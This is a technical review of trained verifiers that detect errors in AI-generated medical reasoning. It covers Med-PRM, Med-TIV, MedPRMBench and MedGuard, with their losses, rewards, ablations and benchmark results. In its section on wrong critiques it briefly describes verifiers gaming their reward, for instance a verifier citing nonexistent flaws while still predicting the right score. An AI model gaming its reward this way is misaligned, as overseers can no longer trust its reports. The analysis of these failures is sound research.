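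The base rate also limits best-of-N. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a verifier that only accepts or rejects, where p is the share of a generator's traces that are right and α is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. (They call α the false-positive rate, but in the terms used here it is the share of errors missed.) If the verifier accepts every right trace, then as N grows, the chance of choosing a right trace approaches:

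p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With α at 0.2, this limit is 92% for a question that the generator gets right 70% of the time, but only 36% for one that it gets right 10% of the time. Sampling more traces can't raise it. False alarms do less harm in best-of-N, because a verifier that rejects some right traces but never accepts a wrong one will almost certainly accept a right trace if the sample is large enough. A verifier for best-of-N should therefore miss as few errors as possible. One that sends flagged traces to physicians must also keep false alarms low enough that the physicians can read what it flags.

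### Correcting scores for a new base rate

A score learned on balanced data overstates the risk when errors are rare, but Bayes' rule gives a correction. Let s be the verifier's probability that a trace is wrong, which is one minus its usual score. The odds of an error are s / (1 − s), and they combine the base rate in training with the evidence in the trace. Prior correction keeps the evidence and replaces the base rate:

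corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

Here b₁ is the base rate in training and b₂ is the base rate in use. The corrected probability is the corrected odds divided by one plus the corrected odds.

Suppose a verifier trained on balanced data gives a trace a 0.80 probability of being wrong, which is odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. If 5% of traces in use are wrong, the odds before seeing the trace are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 4 / 19 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17. A trace would need an original score of 0.95 to have an even chance of being wrong.

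A probability of 0.17 may still justify a flag. If a hospital considers a missed error five times as bad as an unnecessary review, it should flag every trace with a probability above one in six, or about 0.167, and this trace is just above that. The correction doesn't change the order of the traces, so it doesn't change the AUROC or make a weak verifier better at finding errors.

It also assumes that the original scores were accurate for the training data, and that only the proportion of wrong traces has changed. A stronger generator is likely to make the second assumption false, because its remaining errors may look more like correct reasoning. Balancing by question is also hard to correct for. Med-PRM's cap raises the share of wrong traces from 19% to 50% for a question with 13 right and 3 wrong, but leaves it at 75% for one with 4 right and 12 wrong, so no single correction works for both.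 It is safer to adjust the scores using a separate set of labelled traces with the same mix as in use.

Estimating the base rate in use also requires labels, because new questions come without an answer key. If physicians read 200 randomly chosen traces and found errors in 10, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Over that interval, the corrected probability for the same trace ranges from about 0.10 to 0.28.

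## Training the verifier

Developers usually build a verifier by further training a general language model on labelled traces. A scoring verifier is trained to output only numbers. A critique-writing verifier writes an assessment of the trace, sometimes after looking things up, and then gives a verdict. Med-PRM is a well-documented medical scoring verifier, and its closest critique-writing counterpart is Med-TIV, which is trained on Med-PRM's data.

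### The loss functions

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores disagree more with the labels. For an outcome reward model, Yun and colleagues give the standard cross-entropy loss. If y is the trace's label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and r is the verifier's score, then:

loss = −[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)]

A wrong trace with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.11 for a correct trace with the same score, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

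A process reward model adds up the same quantity over the K steps of the trace, each with its own label yᵢ and score rᵢ:

loss = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)], for i = 1 to K

When the label comes from the answer key, the outcome loss raises the score of the whole earlier trace, including its false claim about trimethoprim and hearing. The process loss, given accurate step labels, instead lowers the score of the false step and raises the scores of the other steps.

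A label can also be a fraction. If a step's soft rollout label is 0.63, the loss is lowest when the verifier's score is also 0.63. The verifier then learns how often the generator reaches the keyed answer from that step, not the probability that the step is true.

### How two tokens become a score

Language models output probabilities for tokens, so the score has to come from those. Yun and colleagues put a special marker after every step and train the model to predict "+" there if the step is correct and "-" if it isn't. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw number called a logit. The score uses only two of them, z₊ and z₋:

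r = exp(z₊) / [exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)]

Logits of 2.0 for "+" and 0.5 for "-" give a score of 0.82.

Because the trace already exists, the verifier can score all the steps in one pass. It processes the text from left to right, so the score for step 3 depends only on the text before the marker that follows step 3. If step 6 contradicts step 3, the verifier can lower the score for step 6 but can't change the score for step 3.

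Zheng and colleagues read the scores of their MedPRMBench verifier in the same way. For models available only through an API, they asked for a list of plus and minus signs instead. The list contains no probabilities, so a developer can't adjust the threshold afterwards.

A score from two tokens also doesn't show what is wrong with a step. *EviGen* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier for clinical rationales with one token for "correct" and one for each of five error types, so it suggests which type of error a flagged step contains. GPT-4o-mini created the training errors by altering individual steps. Platt calibration then fits a logistic curve to labelled examples so that the verifier's scores match observed error rates more closely.

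### Combining the step scores

Yun and colleagues judge a whole trace by its lowest step score. One false step is enough to make a trace hallucinated, and the lowest score marks the step a reader should check first. The table compares this rule with the mean and the product for three invented five-step traces.

| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubtful step | 0.96, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
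| One step probably false | 0.96, 0.94, 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Slight doubt about every step | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum flags only the trace with a step that is probably false. The mean passes that trace because four high scores outweigh the low one. The product flags both that trace and the one with slight doubts throughout.

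*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of the step scores for mathematics. This makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product is then the probability that the whole trace is correct, and the trace with slight doubts has only a one in three chance. But a verifier's doubts about different steps usually overlap. If it is unsure whether trimethoprim is safe and three steps depend on this, the product counts the same doubt three times. The product also penalises longer traces. When every step scores 0.92, a three-step trace gets 0.78 and a nine-step trace gets 0.47.

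Leaving out a step can therefore raise a trace's score. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this in mathematics by taking pools of 32 solutions per problem, replacing one solution with a copy of another from which a necessary step had been removed, and checking whether the top choice changed. It changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the Kth root of the product. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points across seven verifiers and two sets of problems, but was only one or two points for a verifier from the Qwen family. A medical trace that skips a check of kidney function could gain in the same way, unless the verifier lowers the score of the later step that needed the check.

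The choice of rule can change which solution the verifier selects with little effect on accuracy. The product and the geometric mean led the Qwen verifier to different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, but the total number of correct answers was 372 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. The choice therefore matters more when a physician will see the selected reasoning than when only the answer will be used.

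The best rule also depends on the training labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that the minimum and the product suit verifiers trained on labels from people or a language model judge. For verifiers trained on rollout labels, the last step's score works significantly better, because each score already estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer. Yun and colleagues define the trace score as the minimum step score for all process reward models. If they also applied this rule to their verifiers trained on rollout labels, some of Med-PRM's advantage over those verifiers may come from the rule rather than the labels.

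### Med-PRM's recipe

Yun and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and updated all of its weights on a single Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They trained it for three passes through the data, in batches of 64 traces, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Each input could have up to 4,096 tokens, with 1,024 reserved for the question and trace and 3,072 for retrieved documents. The documents came first, then the question, then the trace. A marker followed each step of the trace, and the loss applied only at these markers.

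Med-PRM receives retrieved documents during both training and use. In one MedQA question about excess amniotic fluid, the first four steps of the trace are sound, but step 5 includes the false claim that a posterior urethral valve, a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract, can cause the excess. According to a retrieved passage, the blockage causes too little fluid because urine can't get out. Med-PRM's scores stay high through step 4 and fall sharply at step 5, while conventionally trained verifiers, which had no documents, gave steps 5 and 6 fairly high scores.

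The search happens once, before the verifier reads the trace. In training, the search query includes a correct trace, but in use it includes a randomly chosen one, because nobody knows then which trace is correct. If the chosen trace is about the wrong disease, the search may return passages about that disease. The verifier therefore probably gets better documents in training than in use, and may learn to rely on them too much.

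It is also hard to tell how much the verifier gains from reading documents itself. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, the verifier without documents was also trained on labels from a judge without documents, so both the input and the labels differed.

### How Med-TIV checks a trace

Zhang and colleagues built the main version of Med-TIV from Llama 3.1 8B and told it to analyse a trace step by step, then answer 1 if the trace is free of errors and 0 if it contains at least one. The process is a loop:

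1. The verifier reasons in writing about the trace.
2. If it lacks some knowledge, it writes a search query.
3. A search engine adds the three closest matches to the verifier's context, word for word. They come from about 24 million snippets of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks.
4. The verifier reads them and either searches again or gives its verdict.

In the published example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ear and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question is how the drug responsible works against the cancer. The trace attributes the symptoms to taxanes, which stabilise microtubules, part of the cell's internal skeleton. Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as the usual drug before surgery and searches for its side effects. After retrieving evidence that cisplatin can damage hearing, it goes through the options, selects DNA cross-linking as the answer, and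 returns 0.

The verdict is correct, but the critique mostly solves the question again. It doesn't mention the trace's assumption that the patient received a taxane, so a physician would still have to find the faulty step.

The verdict can also provide a score, which is the probability of "1" compared with "0" at that point, computed like Med-PRM's "+" and "-". By then, the verifier's critique usually already supports one answer, so a score near 0 or 1 may reflect that answer more than how likely it is to be right.

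### Reward, update and filter

Med-TIV learns by reinforcement learning, without example critiques to imitate. It writes critiques, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned them. The reward R is the product of two parts:

- **Correctness:** 1 if the verdict matches the trace's label, otherwise 0.
- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning, searches and verdict are in the required format, 0.25 if the output is correct but contains more than ten answer sections, and otherwise 0.

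A correct verdict in a valid format therefore earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the critique was.

The update method is Dr. GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimisation. The verifier makes G separate attempts at the same trace, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

If three of five attempts are right, the average is 0.6. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong ones −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

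A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too fast. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Training maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.3) Aᵢ]

where t runs over the tokens of attempt i, and "clip" replaces values of ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.3 with 1.3. Once a token in a good attempt is 1.3 times as likely as before, the model gains nothing by raising it further. The same holds for a token in a bad attempt once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value.

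Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so if Med-TIV's critique contains a made-up medical fact but its verdict is right, training can also make that error more likely.

When all of the verifier's attempts to judge a trace earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a trace only if at least two attempts earn different rewards, and draw more traces until they have 20,000. With eight attempts in a valid format, a trace that the verifier judges correctly half the time has a 99% chance of passing this filter. At 90% accuracy the chance is 57%, and at 99% it is 8%. As the verifier improves, the filter removes the traces that have become easy, which saves computation.

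The filter also removes traces that the verifier misjudges on every attempt. Some of these are mislabeled, but others contain a plausible false claim that the verifier accepts, and training without them cannot directly correct that error.

### Checking the ablation and the labels

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing versions with and without a component, to see what each part contributes. They report the percentage of MedQA questions answered correctly when the verifier helps choose among a generator's traces, which measures error detection only indirectly.

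| Version | Qwen2.5-7B as generator | AlphaMed-7B as generator |
|---|---|---|
| One trace, no verifier | 60.96 | 71.01 |
| Med-TIV with reinforcement learning only | 69.60 | 76.12 |
| Med-TIV with reinforcement learning and search | 70.54 | 77.14 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to reinforcement learning and call search "essential" for cases that need more knowledge than the model has. The evidence for search is weak, since it added only 12 correct answers on 1,273 questions for one generator and 13 for the other.

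The effect of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because the baseline was measured without a verifier or repeated sampling. Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere that self-consistency alone raises Qwen2.5-7B to 66.38%. If the ablation used similar voting, the verifier without search added about 3.2 points rather than 8.6. Even that gain may not come from training, since the comparison doesn't include an untrained Llama model given the same instructions.

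The ablation doesn't match the main result either. Med-TIV's main result for the same generator is 75.26%, almost five points above the version the table presents as complete. The default settings are a Llama verifier, up to 32 traces per question, and a majority vote among the traces that the verifier passes. Zhang and colleagues don't report different settings for the ablation. Fewer traces or a weaker verifier could explain the lower figure for Qwen, but for AlphaMed the ablation figure is higher than the main result, at 77.14% against 75.65%. The table therefore can't show how much search contributes to the 75.26%.

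Zhang and colleagues' description of the labels is also doubtful. They say they used "human-annotated" labels for whole traces from the Med-PRM dataset, but the only human labels Yun and colleagues describe are for the 180 steps they used to check Gemini's labels. Yun and colleagues don't explain where the released trace labels come from, but people are very unlikely to have read that many traces for a dataset that cost about $20.

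The source of the trace labels matters because Med-TIV's instructions define 1 as "free of errors". If the labels record only whether the final answer matches the key, the reward teaches the verifier to judge the answer rather than the reasoning. A critique that correctly objects to the hearing claim and returns 0 would receive no reward, because the trace's final answer matches the key.

### Scores or critiques

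| | Med-PRM | Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score for every step | A critique and one verdict on the trace |
| Labels used in training | Steps | Whole traces |
| Searches per trace | None of its own, as it receives a fixed set of documents | As many as the verifier requests |
| Training hardware | One A100 | Four H100s, a newer and faster GPU |
| Location of the error | The step with the lowest score | Only what the critique mentions |

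Scoring a trace takes less compute than writing a critique of it. Med-PRM needs one pass through the text, while Med-TIV writes its critique token by token and pauses for each search. Med-TIV also takes more compute to train. The first of its two training rounds produces about 500,000 critiques, from five passes over 20,000 traces with five attempts at each. Even one scoring pass per trace adds up when a generator writes dozens of traces per question. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) raises this objection to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics verifier and replaces it with a tiny network that reads the generator's hidden states. The network adds almost no compute, but the developer needs access to those states.

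Unlike a score of 0.30, a critique can name the disputed fact and the source that contradicts it, which a physician can check. But Med-PRM always gives its lowest score to a particular step, while Med-TIV's critique of the cisplatin trace never identified one. For a physician with little time, a reliable indication of which step is doubtful may be more useful than a page of argument about the whole question.

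Repeated search should help most with unexpected claims. A single search about bladder infections in pregnancy would probably return nothing on trimethoprim and hearing, but Med-TIV could search for that specifically. To do so, it must first treat the claim as uncertain, which it is unlikely to do if it has learned the same error as the generator. Both designs can also retrieve only what their collections contain.

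Zhang and colleagues report better answers with Med-TIV than with Med-PRM, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated search. They ran Med-PRM with Med-TIV's document collection and the same limit of three documents, instead of the guidelines and other sources it had trained with. The two also differ in their labels, training method and form of output.

Med-TIV's reward has no term that rewards useful searches. The search-based verifier in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gets 1.1 points for a correct answer in a valid format, −0.15 for a wrong one and −0.75 for an invalid format. It gets another 0.1 for searching, whether or not the search finds anything, so a wrong answer scores higher after a useless search than without one. This reward has no term for how the verifier interprets its evidence either.

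### When the critique is wrong

A verifier's critique can itself contain hallucinations. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a verifier of mathematical proofs can earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while citing flaws that don't exist. It adds a second verifier, trained to check whether the cited flaws exist and justify the score. In medicine, training the second verifier would require reliable labels for critiques as well as traces, and someone with medical knowledge would have to provide or at least check those labels.

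Another remedy is to give the verdict less weight in the reward. *SEVA* (2026), a verifier that checks claims against sources, assigns only 15% of its main reward to the correct verdict, 30% to links to the evidence, and 30% to the individual reasoning steps. The argument is that a model rewarded mainly for the verdict would learn to guess it and write incoherent reasoning around the guess. But the automatic scoring of the reasoning has to be good, or the model will learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead.

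Developers can also start by training the verifier on good examples. *Critique to Verify* argues that right-or-wrong labels alone don't teach a model why a solution is wrong, and trains on critiques written by a small language model. For MedGuard's search verifier, a teacher model wrote the examples, and a judge kept only those with a correct answer, conclusions consistent with the retrieved evidence, proper use of the search tool and no sign of a leaked reference answer. This filtering addresses the main gap in Med-TIV's reward, provided the judge can recognise a misread source.

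A verifier trained to imitate good critiques can still give wrong verdicts. MedGuard's hallucination detector sometimes identified the right evidence, explained it reasonably and then gave the wrong verdict. Ordinary training spreads the loss over every token of the response, so the verdict contributes very little to it. MedGuard therefore adds a separate loss for the verdict, ln(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)), where s₊ is the model's score for the correct verdict and s₋ is its score for the opposite one.

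Reinforcement learning also went badly in one of MedGuard's experiments, where a 4-billion-parameter model trained across all the tasks drifted towards answering "Safe" and its F1 on drug interactions fell from 57.2% to 14.6%. The developers had more success with a method in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own responses. The advantage of a token is ln q − ln π, where q and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. Unlike Med-TIV's update, this method can discourage one bad sentence in a critique that reaches the right verdict, provided the teacher gives the sentence's tokens lower probabilities than the student does.

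Once a verifier is in use, disagreement among its critiques can indicate that a verdict is unreliable. Ye and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model write ten critiques of each step in mathematics solutions and measured the entropy of the verdicts. The entropy predicted whether the verifier's judgment was right with an AUROC of 0.68, which is modest but better than the other methods they tried. This approach requires ten critiques per step and, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats every time.

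## How well trained verifiers find errors and choose answers

A trained verifier can flag wrong steps in a single trace and help choose among many traces for the same question, but success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. The verifier that scores best on MedPRMBench, the test set of planted errors, hardly improves the choice of answers. Med-PRM improves it by several points, but wrongly flags most of the correct steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted traces.

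### Finding wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues had models mark every step of the 6,500 corrupted test traces in MedPRMBench as correct or wrong. Their main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

PRMScore combines two scores, one for flagging errors and one for accepting sound steps. Zheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter verifier gets 82.5 on the first and 90.8 on the second, for a PRMScore of 86.6.

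A low score on this scale can be worse than random guessing. A verifier that passes every step gets 38.5, which implies that about 37% of the steps are wrong. If so, flipping a coin for each step would score about 49.

| Model | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPRMBench's own verifier | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
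| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM, as released | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 is the best of 20 models that were given instructions but not trained for the task. It flags slightly more of the wrong steps than the trained verifier. The trained verifier's 11-point lead comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms: it wrongly flags about 5% of the correct steps, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. About 90% of the trained verifier's flags in these traces are right, compared with 65% of GPT-5.4's.

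The comparison favours the trained verifier because Zheng and colleagues built its training errors in the same way as the test errors, so it could learn what this dataset counts as wrong. For example, their task description defines a wrong step as one with a false medical fact, flawed logic, a missing prerequisite or a contradiction with the case. It doesn't mention redundancy, but the dataset also labels redundant steps as wrong. On traces with redundant steps, the trained verifier scored 87.5, while nine leading commercial and open models averaged only 64.5, their lowest result for any error type.

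The wording of the request matters too. On a subset of 800 questions, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a validity score for each step instead of a plus or minus sign, and it got about 80.6. The subset may have been easier, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between training and prompting is probably smaller than 11 points. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

QwQ-32B and Meditron3-8B both do worse than a coin flip, with PRMScores of 39.0 and 46.8, but they fail in opposite ways. A typical corrupted trace has between five and six correct steps, and QwQ would wrongly flag nearly five of them. Meditron would raise almost no false alarms but miss nine in ten errors. A physician would find neither useful, and couldn't tell from the PRMScores which problem to expect.

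Med-PRM's problem is closer to QwQ's. The test left out the documents Med-PRM is normally given, and the traces differed from its training data. A different threshold might also remove some of its false alarms, but QwQ outputs only plain labels, so it has no threshold to adjust.

A reader who starts at the top of a trace mainly needs to know where it first goes wrong. The trained verifier flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of corrupted traces, and in 89.0% it did so without a false alarm on an earlier step. The 92.3% rate and the verifier's overall recall imply that it caught only about 69% of the later errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a wider gap. It flagged the first error in 68% of traces but only about 31% of the later ones, as if it often flagged one mistake and then marked the steps that followed from it as correct.

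### Which errors the verifier misses

Zheng and colleagues also measured error recall for each of their 14 error types. The counts overlap because a step can contain more than one type of error.

| Error type | Wrong steps in the test set | Flagged by the trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 904 | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of other valid options | 691 | 96.8% |
| Misleading distractor | 1,034 | 95.5% |
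| Redundant step | 2,880 | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Overconfident statement | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Narrowed diagnosis | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Wrong context | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Wrong timing | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Missing safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

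The verifier misses nearly half of the steps that lack a prerequisite. Such a step can contain no false statement. For example, "Order a CT scan with contrast" is a mistake only if nobody has checked the patient's kidneys, so the verifier has to detect both that a check is required and that it is missing. A wrong number is easier to catch when the correct one appears in the case or in another step.

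The most worrying result in the table is that the verifier misses a third of false medical facts, which are by far the most common type of error in the test set and the closest to what people usually mean by a hallucination. The verifier has 8 billion parameters and reads no documents, so it can probably recognise a false claim only if it has learned the relevant fact. Its high recall for redundant steps raises the overall figure but does little to help someone who wants to catch false claims.

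More training examples help with some of the weak error types. Zheng and colleagues trained one verifier without any traces that contained a missing safety check. They trained a second after removing the same number of traces, matched for source, severity, length and number of errors, but chosen regardless of whether they contained that error. The second verifier flagged 20.2 percentage points more of the missing safety checks. The same experiment gave gains of 10.1 points for false facts and 7.4 for missing prerequisites.

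False alarms increased along with these gains. The share of fully correct traces with at least one flag rose by 1.6 points in the safety experiment and 1.3 in the other two. Across all steps in traces with a missing safety check, the AUROC rose by only 0.2 points, so part of the gain probably comes from scores that moved past the threshold. PRMScore rose by only 0.6 points with the safety examples and not at all with the prerequisite examples, so a developer who relied only on PRMScore might drop the training data that matters most for patients.

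Recall also depends on who wrote the trace. The trained verifier's recall was 81% on expert-written traces and 69% on generated ones. Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, had recall of 66% and 54% when prompted, and three of the other five open models in the comparison also did better on expert-written traces. The other two, one of them QwQ, flag most steps whoever wrote the trace. In use, a verifier would read generated traces, so 69% is the more relevant figure. The overall recall of 75.7% is higher because experts wrote 57% of the test traces.

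### Transfer to and from mathematics

A verifier might learn general habits of checking that also work in other subjects, such as comparing a conclusion with the steps before it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running their medical verifier on two mathematics benchmarks without further training. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, and PRMBench has planted errors of nine types. The medical verifier got an F1 score of 55.3 on ProcessBench and a PRMScore of 64.3 on PRMBench. It ranked fourth out of ten on both, compared with nine existing verifiers that were mostly built for mathematics.

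The ranking overstates the result. On PRMBench, the medical verifier accepted 97.8% of the correct steps but flagged only 24.7% of the wrong ones. This was still better than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which flagged about 8% of the wrong steps when Zheng and colleagues set its threshold to accept the same share of correct steps.

Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to medicine, was worse. Zheng and colleagues first checked whether six mathematics verifiers could reproduce their published ProcessBench results, and only three did. The best of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 62.7 on MedPRMBench and flagged 31.7% of the wrong steps, while the other two flagged about 5%.

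The base model may explain much of this asymmetry. Qwen3-8B is a general model that had presumably learned a good deal of mathematics before its medical training, while a model specialised in mathematics may know little medicine. Medical training alone evidently doesn't produce a good general checker. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same medical data, it scored slightly higher on MedPRMBench, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

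### Judging both members of a pair

The matched responses used to train MedGuard, the guardrail for medical AI systems, also allow a stricter test than accuracy on single responses. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* defines pair accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model judges both the safe and the unsafe response correctly. A model that flags everything judges half of the responses correctly but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A model with 85% accuracy on single responses has a pair accuracy of 72% if its mistakes are independent.

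The table shows averages over five hallucination datasets, some of which include images. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses, much as PRMScore does for steps.

| Model | Macro F1 | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 75.2 | 54.4% |
| MedGuard's hallucination detector, 4B | 82.5 | 67.5% |
| MedGuard's hallucination detector, 9B | 83.9 | 70.1% |
| MedGuard's hallucination detector, 27B | 88.8 | 79.2% |
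| Claude Fable 5, prompted | 90.7 | 82.2% |

Even the largest detector misjudged at least one response in a fifth of the pairs, and on its weakest dataset it judged only 53.7% of pairs correctly. Training improved detectors of every size, but a strong general model with no special training for the task still did slightly better. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 judged only 11.7% of pairs correctly, far below what coin flips would score. This can happen when a model gives both responses the same verdict, a failure that is easier to see in pair accuracy than in other scores.

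MedGuard's developers also tested the full guardrail on 1,405 pairs of traces from MedPRMBench, asking for one verdict per trace. The 9-billion-parameter version had a macro F1 of 85.1, compared with 66.1 for Qwen3.5 at the same size. About a fifth of Qwen3.5's outputs were invalid and counted as mistakes, so not all of the gap comes from more accurate verdicts.

Surprisingly, MedGuard did better when the planted error left the final answer unchanged (92.1) than when the error changed it (80.0). The untrained Qwen model shows a similar gap (75.0 against 59.4), so the cause is probably the questions and not MedGuard's training. The result for unchanged answers is still encouraging because both traces in such a pair reach the same answer, so a verifier can't tell them apart by the answer alone. It could still pick up clues left by the editing, though.

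Once a model has detected an error, locating it seems to add little difficulty. A separate MedGuard model with 27 billion parameters had to classify each of 597 clinical texts as correct or containing an error, and identify any faulty sentence. It classified 77.9% of the texts correctly, and for 77.4% it got both the classification and any faulty sentence right.

### Three ways to choose an answer

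A verifier can help choose an answer by scoring several traces for the same question. Suppose a generator writes six traces for the bladder infection question, where cefalexin is correct, and the verifier gives them these invented scores.

| Trace | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trimethoprim | 0.40 |
| 2 | Trimethoprim | 0.35 |
| 3 | Trimethoprim | 0.30 |
| 4 | Cefalexin | 0.70 |
| 5 | Cefalexin | 0.65 |
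| 6 | Doxycycline | 0.80 |

- **Self-consistency** ignores the scores and takes the most common answer, trimethoprim.
- **Best-of-N** takes the answer of the highest-scoring trace, doxycycline.
- **Score-weighted voting** adds up the scores for each answer. Cefalexin gets 1.35, trimethoprim 1.05 and doxycycline 0.80, so it chooses cefalexin.

Score-weighted voting picks the answer a with the largest Σ rⱼ, where rⱼ is the score of trace j and the sum runs over the traces that end in a. Zhang and colleagues' default method for Med-TIV takes an ordinary vote among the traces that the verifier passes. This method would also choose cefalexin here, by two votes to one with a cut-off of 0.5.

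A bad verifier harms score-weighted voting less than it harms best-of-N. If the verifier gives every trace the same score, the result is an ordinary vote. If the scores are random, they partly cancel out over many traces. With random scores, best-of-N is no better than picking a trace at random.

Yun and colleagues' results for verifiers trained on soft and hard rollout labels show this tolerance. Choosing among 64 Llama traces per question, the two verifiers averaged 69.0% and 67.5% with best-of-N, as reported earlier, both below self-consistency's 70.0%. With score-weighted voting, they reached 71.0% and 70.6%. Yun and colleagues reasonably conclude that best-of-N is the more revealing test of a verifier.

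### How much the verifier adds to voting

Studies often compare a verifier's result with the accuracy of a single trace, so the reported gain includes the benefit of voting. Yun and colleagues report that the accuracy of Meerkat-8B, a medical model, rises from 66.65% to 80.35% on MedQA with their verifier, Med-PRM. Voting alone (self-consistency) reaches 76.04% with the same 64 traces. Voting therefore accounts for 9.4 points of the rise and Med-PRM for the other 4.3, or about 55 of the 1,273 questions.

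The next table makes the same comparison for three verifiers on MedQA. The last column is the gain over voting, in percentage points.

| Verifier | Generator | Voting alone | Voting with the verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.86% | 78.24% | 3.38 |
| Med-PRM | UltraMedical-8B | 75.63% | 79.87% | 4.24 |
| Med-PRM | Meerkat-8B | 76.04% | 80.35% | 4.31 |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.38% | 75.26% | 8.88 |
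| Med-TIV | AlphaMed-7B | 74.23% | 75.65% | 1.42 |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-32B | 75.26% | 75.96% | 0.70 |
| MedPRMBench's verifier | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.10% | 76.12% | 1.02 |
| MedPRMBench's verifier | UltraMedical-8B | 78.00% | 79.10% | 1.10 |
| MedPRMBench's verifier | Meerkat-8B | 75.81% | 76.04% | 0.24 |

Med-PRM's gains are fairly steady across its three generators. It also beat self-consistency in best-of-N with all three, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The gains vary more across benchmarks. With Llama's traces and best-of-N, Med-PRM did no better than voting on 500 MedMCQA questions but beat it by 8.3 points on open-ended case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The percentages imply that the case-report set has about 120 cases, so 8.3 points amounts to ten cases.

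Med-TIV's gain over voting alone shrinks as the generator improves. With Qwen2.5-32B, the gain is 0.7 points, or nine questions. Accuracy rises 2.75 points, from 73.21% for a single trace to 75.96% with Med-TIV, and voting alone accounts for 2.05 of those points, but Zhang and colleagues describe the full rise as evidence that a small verifier can guide a much larger generator.

All three generators also reach almost the same accuracy with Med-TIV, between 75.3% and 76.0%, though their starting accuracies range from 61% to 73%. This would happen if the verifier mostly solved each question itself and kept the traces that agreed with its own answer. The final accuracy would then depend mainly on the verifier's medical knowledge, and a generator that started with higher accuracy would gain little. Med-TIV's critique of the cisplatin trace fits this explanation, because it largely answered the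 question again. One way to test the explanation would be to have the verifier answer the same questions directly, with its search tool, and compare its accuracy with 76%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Med-TIV improves accuracy on MedXpertQA by 32%. This is a relative gain, from 12.15% with a single trace to 16.04%, on a test where random guessing gets 10%. They also report that Med-TIV needs only an eighth as many traces as earlier verifiers, because it reaches 72.1% on MedQA with four traces while Med-PRM reaches 70.0% with 32. That comparison includes only the computation used to generate traces, not Med-TIV's critiques and searches, so the total reduction in computation is smaller and might disappear.

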